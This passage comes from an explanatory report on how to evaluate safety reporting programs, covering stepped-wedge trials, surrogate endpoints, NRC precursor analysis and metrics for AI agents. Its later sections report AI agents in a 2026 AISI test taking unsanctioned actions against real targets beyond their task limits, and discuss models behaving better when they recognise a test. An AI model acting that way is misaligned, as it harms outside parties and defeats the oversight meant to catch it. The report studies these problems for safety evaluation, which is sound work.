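An evaluator can fit the same model when the organisers choose the order. The βⱼ terms still remove anything that affects every group equally, but they can't remove a change that affects only the groups that have just joined. If the organisers start with the companies that have had the most incidents lately, regression to the mean will make incidents fall soon after those companies join. If they start with the keenest companies, those companies may already have been improving. If a lottery sets the order instead, a company that hires an excellent head of safety in quarter 3 is as likely to still be waiting as to have joined.

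A trial in two British hospitals shows what can go wrong when start dates are not random. *Translating staff experience into organisational improvement* (Pannick, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2017) describes a program in which ward staff met briefly each day to record problems from the previous 24 hours, and a facilitator pressed managers to solve those the ward could not. Seven wards joined in steps. The researchers thought it would be counterproductive to insist on random dates, so each ward joined when its senior staff felt able to support the program.

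The main outcome was an excess stay, defined as one more than 24 hours longer than the local average for similar patients. This happened to 26.0% of patients before their ward joined and 26.3% afterwards. But stays had been getting shorter over time. After adjusting for this trend, patients' health and the number of admissions, the researchers estimated that the program raised the odds of an excess stay by 32% (95% interval 10% to 58%). In months when a ward held the meetings often and recorded many problems, the program instead seemed to lower the odds by 21%.

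Pannick and colleagues think that the less committed wards used the meetings to record frustrations and then waited for managers to act. That is plausible, but a ward with enough staff to hold daily meetings might also send patients home sooner. The overall increase in length of stay is hard to interpret too. Wards had more admissions per month after joining (77 compared with 64), and during the study one hospital was preparing for a merger and the other was installing a new electronic record system. Since the wards chose their own start dates, the program may have made stays longer or may just have started at a bad time.

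Choosing the dates at random would not have fully solved this with only seven wards, because randomization balances groups only on average. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and one of those runs in order from the most dangerous group to the safest. Hussey and Hughes developed their methods around a trial planned in 24 county health districts. According to *Stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, a review of the statistical methods, they considered even 24 districts few enough to need a different way of calculating uncertainty.

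A permutation test avoids part of this problem, since there are 369,600 ways to divide 12 companies equally among four joining dates. It gives a valid p-value even with few groups, but it can't make the estimate more precise.

### Effects that grow with time

The standard model assumes that the program reaches its full effect as soon as a group joins, which is unlikely for a reporting program. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials...* what the model estimates when the effect changes with time since joining. The estimate is a weighted sum of the effects after one period, two periods and so on, and some weights are negative. The weights depend on the number of steps and on φ (phi), the share of the variation in groups' averages that comes from lasting differences between groups. The table applies their formula to four steps with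 φ = 0.5, which they consider reasonable for such trials. The effects in the last row are invented.

| Periods since joining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the standard estimate | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Incidents prevented per period | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The standard estimate is 0.90 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.9. The program actually prevented an average of eight incidents per period, but this estimate makes it look as if it caused about three extra. Two-way fixed effects regressions can go wrong in the same way, and randomising the rollout order does not prevent this error.

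Kenny and colleagues reanalysed two real trials. The first tested removing weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards. The standard model estimated that this made stays about 12% longer, while a model that let the effect change over time put the average increase at about 26%. The second trial, in Washington State, tested treating the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections without examining those partners. The standard model suggested a slight benefit (an odds ratio of 0.95) and the more flexible model a slight harm (1.17), but neither estimate was statistically significant.

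They recommend against using the standard model for a trial's main analysis unless there is good reason to expect an immediate effect. The evaluator can instead estimate a separate effect for each length of time since joining, then report either the average or the long-run effect, as chosen in advance. These estimates are less precise, especially for the long run, because only the first group to join has been in the program for the longest time. In the Washington trial, the 95% interval for the long-run odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 3.18, compared with 0.86 to 1.04 under the standard model.

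Collecting data for a few more periods after everyone has joined makes the long-run estimate more precise. Assuming that the effect levels off after a certain time also helps, if the assumption is right.

The steps should also be longer than the time it takes to turn a report into a fix. If that takes six months and the 12 companies join at three-month intervals, Group A would show its first improvement in quarter 4, when only Group D was still waiting to join. Steps of nine months or a year would work better, though the trial would then last about four years and probably span several generations of AI models.

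### Lessons that reach the groups still waiting

Contamination is a particular problem in a stepped rollout because it tends to get worse over time. As more groups join, more lessons circulate and fewer groups remain for comparison. Suppose the waiting companies in the example hear about some of the fixes and cut their own incidents by 5% in quarter 3 and 10% in quarter 4. The ratio between members and waiting companies would be 0.80 in quarter 2, 0.84 in quarter 3 and 0.89 in quarter 4. The program would appear to be wearing off because its benefits were spreading to the waiting companies.

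Pannick and colleagues believe contamination may have hidden part of their program's effect, because managers sometimes directed help to wards that had not joined yet. Physiotherapists and occupational therapists also worked on several wards. An evaluator can limit contamination by putting organisations that share staff or suppliers in the same group, and can ask waiting groups at each step which lessons they have already heard.

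### Records that change on joining

A lottery does not correct for changes in how groups record events, because joining the program causes those changes. Even a perfectly randomised trial that relied on the groups' own records could therefore find that a successful program had increased incidents.

Pannick and colleagues avoided this by taking lengths of stay from routine hospital data, which administrators extracted without knowing about the study. They also counted incident reports, which rose by 28% in the months when wards ran the program well. Fewer patients had excess stays in those months, but an evaluator who treated the reports as a measure of harm would have concluded that the wards had become more dangerous.

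### Randomised trials of reporting

Chaneliere, Buchet-Poyau and colleagues (2024), in *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate...*, came close to randomising a staff reporting program. They gave 35 French primary care facilities the same online form for reporting incidents. After six months, they picked 17 by lottery to receive extra support, which consisted of online training, a risk adviser chosen from the staff and six meetings to analyse incidents.

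In the next 15 months, staff at those 17 facilities filed 162 valid reports, while staff at the other 18 filed 60. The estimated ratio was 2.7, but its 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 11, so the trial did not establish that the support increased reporting. The average reporting rate fell in both groups, from about 0.8 reports per full-time worker per year to 0.45 with the support and 0.24 without it, so the support may have slowed a loss of interest. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm. Because every facility had the reporting form, it also could not show whether having a reporting system is better than having none.

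A British trial did measure harm, but the reports came from patients instead of staff. In the Patient Reporting and Action for a Safe Environment (PRASE) program, patients answered a questionnaire about safety on their ward and described anything that had worried them. Ward staff then met to plan improvements. Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017), in *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, randomly assigned 17 wards to the program and 16 to wait. This was a *waitlist trial*, in which the waiting wards all received their patients' feedback after 12 months instead of joining in stages.

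After a year, the program had made no significant difference. The share of patients free of four common harms, including falls and pressure ulcers, was almost identical in the two groups (a difference of −0.03 percentage points, 95% interval −3.6 to 3.5). When only harms that arose on the ward were counted, the program wards did better by 1.6 points, but the interval ran from −0.6 to 3.8. More than 95% of patients were already free of such harms, which left little room for improvement.

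Many wards also did little with the feedback. Only 4 of the 17 carried out at least 75% of the program, and only three of the planning teams included doctors. Lawton and colleagues point out that the estimated benefit grows when the analysis accounts for compliance, reaching 5.4 points for wards that met the 75% standard. But this type of analysis assumes that the other wards gained nothing, so it attributes the whole difference to the few that complied. The estimate would rise whether or not complying had helped, and the interval, from −3.9 to 14.6, still includes zero.

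Poor take-up also makes a trial much less likely to detect a benefit. Only 7 of the 17 supported facilities in the French trial held all six meetings. Suppose the same share of members, 41%, carry out a program fully, and it cuts incidents by 20% at those members and has no effect at the rest. The average reduction is then about 8%, and detecting it takes nearly seven times as many incidents as detecting a 20% reduction. Leaving out the members who did little would defeat the purpose of the lottery, because those members may differ from the rest.

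### One checklist, three designs

Researchers have used three study designs to evaluate the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which is not a reporting program, and have reached different conclusions. The checklist has 19 items that surgical teams go through around an operation, and it aims to improve communication and make care more consistent.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
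| Eight hospitals in eight cities, 2009 | Before and after | Complications fell from 11% to 7%, deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario, 2014 | Before and after a province-wide policy | No significant change in deaths or complications |
| Two hospitals in Norway, 2015 | Stepped-wedge trial | Complications fell significantly |

The first study, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (2009), covered hospitals in cities including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. It followed more than 7,600 patients, according to The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*. It had no comparison group, so the checklist's effect could not be separated from that of anything else that improved surgery in those hospitals that year.

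Many hospitals adopted the checklist soon afterwards, and Ontario encouraged all of its hospitals to use it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after. Each period included more than 100,000 operations, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and 0.71% of patients died in the period before adoption. That is at least 710 deaths, enough to detect a reduction of about 15%. If the checklist had nearly halved deaths, as the first study suggested, this study would almost certainly have detected the reduction.

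The Ontario study might still have missed a benefit that took longer than three months to appear. The hospitals may also not really have used the checklist. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the hospitals' own reports of 100% compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Ontario's hospitals also started with about half the death rate of the eight hospitals in the first study, so they may have had fewer preventable deaths.

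In the Norwegian trial, five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order. The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reports significant falls in total complications, infections, bleeding, and heart and lung complications in a sample of 4,475. The review also describes two serious weaknesses in the trial, although random order should have made it the most reliable of the three studies. Five specialties are too few for randomisation to even out the differences between them, and the operations with the checklist differed from those without it in specialty, type of anaesthesia and urgency.

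The researchers also excluded 25.6% of the operations in the checklist periods because the teams had not followed the checklist. Suppose a quarter of all operations are rushed, 30% of rushed operations and 10% of the others lead to complications, and teams skip the checklist in every rushed operation and no others. The overall complication rate is 15%. If the researchers exclude rushed operations from the checklist periods but not from the earlier ones, a useless checklist will seem to cut complications from 15% to 10%. Nobody investigated why the teams skipped the checklist, so the true bias may have been smaller. It may also have been partly offset, because the remaining checklist patients were more likely to need emergency surgery, which is riskier.

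The three results could all be roughly right if the checklist helps teams that use it properly but requiring every hospital to use it does not lead to proper use. A legislature considering a reporting duty needs evidence like Ontario's, while a company deciding whether to run a program well can learn more from the other two results.

### Randomising companies that use AI

There are too few frontier developers for a useful stepped-wedge trial, even if all of them agreed to join in random order. Far more companies use AI, and the organisers of a voluntary program could reasonably assign their starting dates by lot. All the companies would have to install the same automatic logs at least one period before the first group joined. They would also have to keep to their assigned dates, even if an incident made them want to join sooner. Recruiting enough companies at once may be difficult. The French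 trial needed 50 facilities and found 36. *The batched stepped wedge design* describes a variant that allows for recruitment delays by letting groups start in batches.

A single large company could instead randomise the order in which its regional offices or product teams join the program. A bank's regional offices might all use the same AI model for the same work, which would make them easy to compare. Product teams differ more, and their engineers talk to each other, so lessons would spread quickly to the teams still waiting.

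A program that has already enrolled everyone can still randomise parts of what it does. Suppose it sends out 20 non-urgent lessons a year, each about one type of failure, such as agents making the same payment twice. For each lesson, the staff randomly choose six of the 12 companies to receive it immediately, and the other six get it three months later. If each type of failure occurs about three times per company per quarter, the waiting companies will have about 360 of these failures over the year (20 × 6 × 3), just over the 354 needed to detect a 20% reduction.

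This trial delays each lesson by only three months and doesn't keep anyone out of the program. Automatic logs are still necessary, because staff who have just read about duplicate payments will notice more of them. The trial can show whether sending the lessons helps, but not whether the program makes companies safer, because all 12 companies are in it throughout.

Organisers could test two parts of a program, such as written alerts and visits from an analyst, in the same stepped rollout. They could test the parts side by side in different groups (a concurrent design) or allow groups to receive both (a factorial design). *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) found in simulations that concurrent designs were usually slightly better at detecting effects.

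### The ethics of making companies wait

A stepped rollout withholds safety information from people who could use it. If the program works as well as in the 12-company example and could have enrolled everyone in quarter 2, the staggered start allows 180 incidents that the program would have prevented. That may be acceptable if the incidents are blocked attempts to reach a server, but not if they are injuries to patients.

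Many programs can't enrol everyone at once anyway. A new program may have only enough analysts to add three companies a quarter, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. Kenny and colleagues give two reasons to use a stepped rollout: practical limits like these, and cases where it seems unethical to withhold a treatment from some people entirely. But if the program has enough staff for all 12 companies, the organisers are delaying nine of them only for the sake of the study and should say so.

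The groups that wait are not necessarily worse off, because nobody knows whether the program works. PRASE had no detectable benefit, and the daily ward meetings may have lengthened patients' stays. But a stepped rollout commits every group to joining before the results are in, whereas a waitlist trial can stop after the first year if the program seems useless or harmful.

But uncertainty about a program as a whole doesn't justify withholding a particular warning. If a report shows that an AI agent will reveal customers' passwords when someone words a request in a certain way, every company that uses the agent should hear about it that day, whether or not it has joined the program. The organisers should write down in advance what counts as urgent and let someone other than the evaluator decide each case. Sharing urgent warnings will make the program look less effective, because companies still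 waiting to join will receive some of its most valuable lessons. The trial will then measure only what membership adds to those warnings.

Consent is harder to settle because a bank can agree to wait six months for a lesson, but its customers bear much of the risk and will probably never hear of the trial. Pannick and colleagues did not ask individual patients or staff for consent, and they describe this as routine for changes to how a hospital runs. For AI, the organisers could delay only lessons about failures that cost customers little and that the company can reverse, such as a duplicate payment that it refunds the next day.

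## Precursors as outcome measures

Even a well-designed rollout will show little if there are too few accidents to compare. Evaluators can then count a *precursor* instead, an event or condition that lies on the path to the accident and happens more often. For example, trains pass red signals far more often than they collide, so an evaluator might detect a halving of red-signal passings in months, where detecting a halving of collisions would take decades.

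The extra speed comes at the cost of an extra assumption, because a precursor is only one part of what determines the number of accidents:

accidents = precursors × probability that a precursor becomes an accident + accidents that happen without the precursor

A fall in precursors is evidence of improved safety only if the other two quantities stay about the same. In the invented example below, crews overrun 1,000 red signals a year. Most of these overruns are minor, with the train stopping within a few metres. One in 10,000 minor overruns ends in a collision, compared with one in 100 serious ones. A reporting program halves the number of minor overruns, which crews often report, and has no effect on the serious ones.

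| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor overruns | 900 | 450 | −50% |
| Serious overruns | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| All overruns | 1,000 | 550 | −45% |
| Expected collisions | 1.09 | 1.045 | −4% |

An evaluator who counted all overruns would easily detect the 45% fall and might claim that the program had nearly halved the risk of a collision.

### When the precursor falls and deaths rise

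Doctors once relied on a precursor that improved while the outcome got worse. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

In *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, researchers first tried the drugs on eligible patients and kept only the patients whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Within a year they had to stop giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 3.5% on the placebo, according to Wiki Journal Club.

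The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats. But they evidently killed patients by some other route. A fix that follows an incident report could likewise reduce the precursor while causing harm in another way. Suppose a bank installs an automatic check after reports of duplicate payments. Duplicates fall, but staff stop reading the payments themselves and miss a large fraud that the check can't detect.

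In 1989 the statistician Prentice set out what a valid substitute outcome, or *surrogate endpoint*, would have to do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome people care about. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, breaks this down into four conditions. For a reporting program they would be:

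1. The program reduces accidents.
2. The program reduces the precursor.
3. The precursor and accidents are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the precursor, the program has no remaining effect on accidents.

The heart drugs failed the first condition because they increased deaths. The overruns in the table would fail the fourth because collisions rise from 1.09 to 1.9 per thousand overruns once the program starts.

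The fourth condition matters most and is the hardest to meet. If a program also prevented accidents by another route, such as better emergency training, the condition would not be met even if the precursor were useful. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. But a small study can pass it too easily, because an adjusted effect on accidents that is "not significant" may mean that the precursor captured the whole effect, or that there were too few accidents to detect what remained.

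When accidents are rare, checking the first condition is also circular. Evaluators need enough accidents to show that the program reduced them, and if they had that many, they wouldn't need a precursor. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. For a reporting program, the criteria are most useful as a list of what could go wrong. To justify using a precursor, evaluators need other evidence that links it to accidents.

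### Fixed ratios

In 1931 Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, proposed the oldest link between precursors and serious harm, a ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries to every major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers have concluded that reducing the harmless accidents at the base will reduce major injuries in proportion.

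But the ratio doesn't show that the harmless accidents and the major injuries have the same causes. In one factory, most of the 300 harmless accidents might be trips on a wet floor, while the major injury comes from a metal press. Rubber mats might then reduce the harmless accidents from 300 to 150 for each major injury, but the factory would have just as many major injuries.

Evidence from speed cameras in Britain gives some reason to doubt that severe and minor events fall by the same proportion. Mountain and colleagues estimated that cameras reduced injury accidents by more than twice the percentage by which they reduced fatal and serious ones. The estimate for fatal and serious accidents is uncertain enough that the two reductions could just about be equal, so this is weak evidence against a fixed ratio between severe and minor events.

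The ratio also depends on how many harmless events people record. If a reporting program doubles the share of near misses that staff write down, the base of the triangle doubles without any change in safety.

### Shared causes

A more modest claim, which safety researchers call the *common cause hypothesis*, is that near misses and accidents have the same causes, whatever the ratio between them. For example, if branches hiding a signal lead some crews to pass it harmlessly and others to collide, cutting the branches back should reduce both. Wright, in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that earlier studies never properly tested the hypothesis because they confused the severity and frequency of events with their causes.

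*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one UK railway company. In a 2004 article on UK railway data, the same two researchers had reported that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in their share of near misses, events with damage, and events with injury or death. Chance alone would produce about one such difference, so the causes matched closely but perhaps not completely. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) ran a similar test on incidents in which Dutch trains passed red signals, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

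These results support using near misses to find out what needs fixing, but give weaker support for using them to measure whether accidents have fallen. Suppose tiredness causes 30% of near misses and 30% of accidents. Halving tiredness should then reduce both by about 15%, provided nothing else changes. But often an error ends in a near miss rather than an accident because a colleague or a safety device caught it in time. If colleagues become less watchful because errors are now rarer, near misses can fall while accidents don't.

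Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, frame the hypothesis in terms of networks of influencing factors. This version is stricter than one based on lists of causes, because two events can have all the same causes and still differ in how those causes interacted.

The data may also make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. Wright's research used reports from CIRAS, a confidential reporting system for UK railway staff, and staff may be more willing to report errors that resemble accidents they have heard about.

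An evaluator can make the assumption easier to believe by tracking one cause at a time. If a program led railroads to cut back branches, then crews should less often pass signals because branches hid them, and any accidents with that cause should also become rarer. A fall in near misses from unrelated causes would suggest that something other than the program had an effect.

### Modelled probabilities

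The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, takes a third approach. Its analysts estimate how likely each precursor was to end in an accident, rather than treating all precursors alike. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the program to a 1978 expert review that recommended analysing precursors, and to the accident at Three Mile Island the following year.

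The accident that the program tracks is damage to the reactor core. When something upsets a running plant, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of power, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given that upset. When equipment breaks but nothing upsets the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

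An event counts as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least one in a million. For upsets, the threshold is higher at plants where a lasting loss of normal cooling would give a probability above one in a million, so that routine shutdowns don't count. If the probability is at least one in a thousand, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators powered its safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply for one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running. They restored outside power after about 25 hours, and the core was unharmed.

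NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) works out how close this came to an accident. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Set the probability of losing outside power to 1, because it had happened.
2. Mark as failed whatever did not work that day, including the clogged strainer and a fire pump that was out for maintenance.
3. Give most of the equipment that did work its usual chance of failing. Both generators ran throughout, but in the model either could have broken down.
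4. Add up the probabilities of every combination of failures that would have damaged the core.

The storm's total CCDP was 8 in 10,000, or one in 1,250, which is more than 400 times this plant's threshold of 1.8 in a million. In the most likely combination, both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. That combination has a probability of about 2.3 in 10,000 and contributes 35% of the total.

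The analysts accounted for the chance that working equipment would fail, so they could rate the storm as far more serious than a routine shutdown, even though neither harmed anyone. A simple count of precursors would give the storm the same weight as an event 400 times less dangerous.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the model. Uncertainty about failure rates alone gives a range from one in 10,000 to one in 500. US plants also keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies, and the model assumes that staff could have used them if the main generators had failed. Without that assumption, the CCDP rises almost tenfold, to 7.8 in 1,000, and the storm becomes a "significant" precursor. The storm also counts as "significant" if operators were five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment as the model assumes. Nobody used the equipment that day, so we can't tell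 from the event which assumption is right.

### What a series of modelled precursors can show

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors at US plants from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. The overall rate showed no significant trend over the decade. Hunter reads the lack of a significant increase as a sign that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective.

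That conclusion needs more evidence. The rate might also have stayed flat with less oversight, and a test with no significant result may have missed a real change. For example, failures of emergency generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total on record, yet their ten-year trend wasn't significant either. Only one of the nine groups that Hunter tested had a significant trend, a decrease at one type of reactor. If the nine tests were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant trend.

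The count is also a poor guide to total risk. Two of the 74 precursors, one of them the Iowa storm, account for about 65% of the risk. Preventing the other 72 would have reduced the count by 97% but the risk by only about 35%. Weighting each precursor by its probability solves this, but it brings back the problem of small numbers, because the 74 precursors give no more information about total risk than roughly five equally serious ones would.

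Changes to the model can also alter the series. In 2018, analysts began to include earthquakes when they calculated the risk from broken equipment, and in 2020 they added high winds. A broken pump that fell just below the threshold in 2017 might exceed it today, so the number of precursors could rise even if plants were no less safe. An evaluator could avoid this by recalculating the risk of older events with the current model.

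The probabilities are also hard to check. The seven most recent significant precursors on the NRC's list, as of July 2024, happened between June 1985 and February 2002. Their probabilities add up to 0.031, which implies a 97% chance that none of them would damage a core, and none did. But if every probability had been ten times higher, there would still have been about a 73% chance of the same outcome.

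Modelled probabilities are still the best of the three links, because they distinguish dangerous precursors from trivial ones and rest on assumptions explicit enough for others to dispute. But they require a detailed model of how the system fails, which few industries have.

### Near misses that the program collects itself

The outcome has to come from a source independent of the reporting program, such as automatic logs, sensors or random audits. People who run these programs often suggest using their own near-miss reports as the precursor, but this is almost always a mistake, because a good program persuades people to report more.

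The NRC's program avoids much of this problem because plants must legally report the relevant events, and inspectors provide a second source. One of the ten precursors in 2024, for which the plant had not filed an event report, was identified through an inspection finding.

Even with perfect records, near misses can rise while harm falls. Suppose staff at a hospital make 100 serious medication errors a year. They catch 80 before the patient takes the drug, and the other 20 cause harm. Nurses then learn through a reporting program to double-check the most dangerous drugs, and staff catch 95 of the 100. Harmful errors have fallen by 75%, from 20 to 5, but near misses have risen by 19%, from 80 to 95.

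This happens because the program works between the precursor and the accident. The evaluator should count all 100 errors and separately measure the share that staff catch. A program meant to prevent errors should reduce the total, and a program meant to catch them should increase the share caught. Deciding which change to expect before the program starts makes it harder to present any change as a success.

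### Candidate precursors for AI agents

For AI agents, a natural precursor is an unauthorised action, meaning something the agent does outside the limits of its task. Companies could use routine monitoring to count these actions per 1,000 attempts at a task. This covers real work, but the work changes from month to month. To keep the work constant, a tester could instead give agents the same tasks every few months, though these may differ from what agents do for customers.

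A recent incident gives an idea of the numbers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge a total of 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which took place in 10 of the runs. Breaking these down by model gives very different rates:

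| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The calculation uses runs instead of actions because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs weren't fully independent either, since later agents found and reused things that an earlier one left behind. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows.

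If a precursor occurs in 8% of runs, detecting a drop to 4% would take about 600 independent runs before a change and 600 after it. A large company could collect that many quickly, but it might wait decades to count enough catastrophes.

But the 8% doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could complete the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

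A test without safeguards would also be the wrong outcome measure for many reporting programs. If reports led developers to improve their filters, a test with the filters turned off could not detect the improvement. The evaluator should test the whole system as customers use it, and could also test the model alone to see whether it had changed.

### Why the rate can change when the risk does not

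Changing which models a company uses can change its rate of precursors, even if its reporting program has no effect. In AISI's challenge, 21% of Mythos 5's runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with about 1% of all other runs. If a company replaced Mythos 5 with the other models, its rate could fall from 21% to about 1%. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could raise the rate, judging by the British government's tests with simulated attacks. Testers can separate the effect of a new model from other changes by running the old and new models side by side on the same tasks, while the old one is still available.

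Better monitoring has the opposite effect from a better model, because it raises the recorded rate even if agents behave no worse. To measure this effect, a company could store a random sample of old runs and check them again with the new monitor. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep automated detection current as models and threats change, and how to balance sensitivity against the number of alerts people must review. False alarms matter as much as missed actions here. If one run in 100 contains an unauthorised action, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the other runs will produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases.

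Testers may have to change the test to make it safer. After the July incident, AISI announced tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and extra checks that tasks are solvable as intended. Repeating the test unchanged to keep the series consistent would be reckless, but a lower rate in the next round could come entirely from the new conditions. A simulated internet would let testers repeat the old conditions safely, provided the models didn't notice it was simulated.

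Any standard test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 4%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 1%, although that version is just as dangerous in ordinary use. The bias can also go the other way, because an agent that believes a scenario is fictional may take more risks than it would in real work. AISI doesn't know how far its own agents believed this. Comparing test results with logs from real work would help to reveal either bias.

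Developers can also improve the score without making the model safer. If a regulator publishes a standard test and penalises bad results, developers will probably train their models on similar tasks. The models may learn to behave well on those tasks and nowhere else. Testers can check for this by keeping some tasks secret and comparing failure rates on the secret and published tasks. If failures fall by 80% on the published tasks and by 10% on the secret ones, the 10% is a better guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

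Companies can manipulate routine monitoring in a different way, because they decide what counts as unauthorised. A company that gives its agents wider permissions will record fewer violations, just as managers at Dallas/Fort Worth recorded fewer controller errors by calling them something else. An outside auditor could check for this by applying the old permissions to a sample of new runs.

### Whether any AI precursor predicts harm

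No published study seems to have shown that a fall in any AI precursor leads to a fall in serious harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage, and researchers do not yet know how forecasting could identify indicators of new kinds of failure.

The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models show that unauthorised actions can lead to harm. But an evaluator can't tell from these incidents whether halving unauthorised actions would halve successful attacks or would mostly remove harmless actions, as in the example of the red signals.

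An analyst could try to apply the NRC's method to AISI's most serious case, in which a person outside the institute refused to approve what the agent was trying to do. The analyst would set the probability of the agent's attempt to 1, then estimate how often such a person would have missed it and how much damage would have followed. If reviewers miss one attempt in ten, the case was 100 times as dangerous as it would be if they miss one in 1,000. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often generators fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often people fail to stop an AI agent. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, but that judgement has not yet been converted into a probability.

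Researchers could start with harms that are common enough to count. Suppose 100 companies use agents to make payments. Researchers could record how often the agents try to exceed spending limits and how much money each company loses to their mistakes. Careless companies may have more of both, so a correlation wouldn't be enough. A better test would be to tighten controls at randomly chosen companies and check whether losses fall along with the attempts. If both fell, evaluators would have some basis for using the attempts as a measure of payment losses. They would still need separate evidence before using the same precursor for a rarer harm, such as an attack on another company.

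## An evaluation plan for an AI reporting program

Suppose a US research agency wants to start a confidential reporting program for AI agents that make payments. Five developers supply the models, and 48 banks, insurers and retailers use them to pay invoices and issue refunds. Staff at member companies can report an agent's mistake or near miss without fear of punishment. Analysts work out the cause and send the lesson to the other members.

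The agency would have no ready-made evaluation to copy. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. They point out that the EU's AI Act, which requires some companies to monitor their systems after release, specifies no method of analysis.

The proposals by Mengesha and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues seem to be the closest work from 2026. Both classify whether a type of harm is growing or shrinking, but neither estimates what a reporting program contributed. Mengesha and colleagues label a harm "mitigating" when use grows and harm per use falls, and take this to suggest that existing safeguards are working. The same pattern could equally mean that developers released a better model.

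### The year before launch

The agency first has to decide what to count. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count, and over what period. For this program, the agency could ask how many of the payments that AI agents issue at the 48 companies each month go to the wrong recipient, are for the wrong amount, or are sent more than once.

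Each night, software at each company compares every payment with the invoice or refund request, so it counts mistakes even if nobody reports them. The evaluator also counts the distinct faults behind the mistakes, because one fault can cause hundreds of wrong payments.

The software should run for at least 12 months before the reporting program launches, so that the baseline covers every season. Companies might get a longer baseline by running the software on old payment records, if those show which payments an agent made. The C3RS railroads could supply three or four years of earlier records.

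To join, companies must also agree to provide exposure data, which here means the number of payments their agents issue each month, broken down by model version. Some C3RS sites told Ranney and colleagues that their traffic was steady but gave no figures, so the evaluators could not check this.

### Registering the analysis

The evaluator then publishes a dated document that states the main outcome, the dates, the statistical model and the smallest effect worth having. This step, called *pre-registration*, lets readers see whether the evaluator chose the analysis before or after seeing the results.

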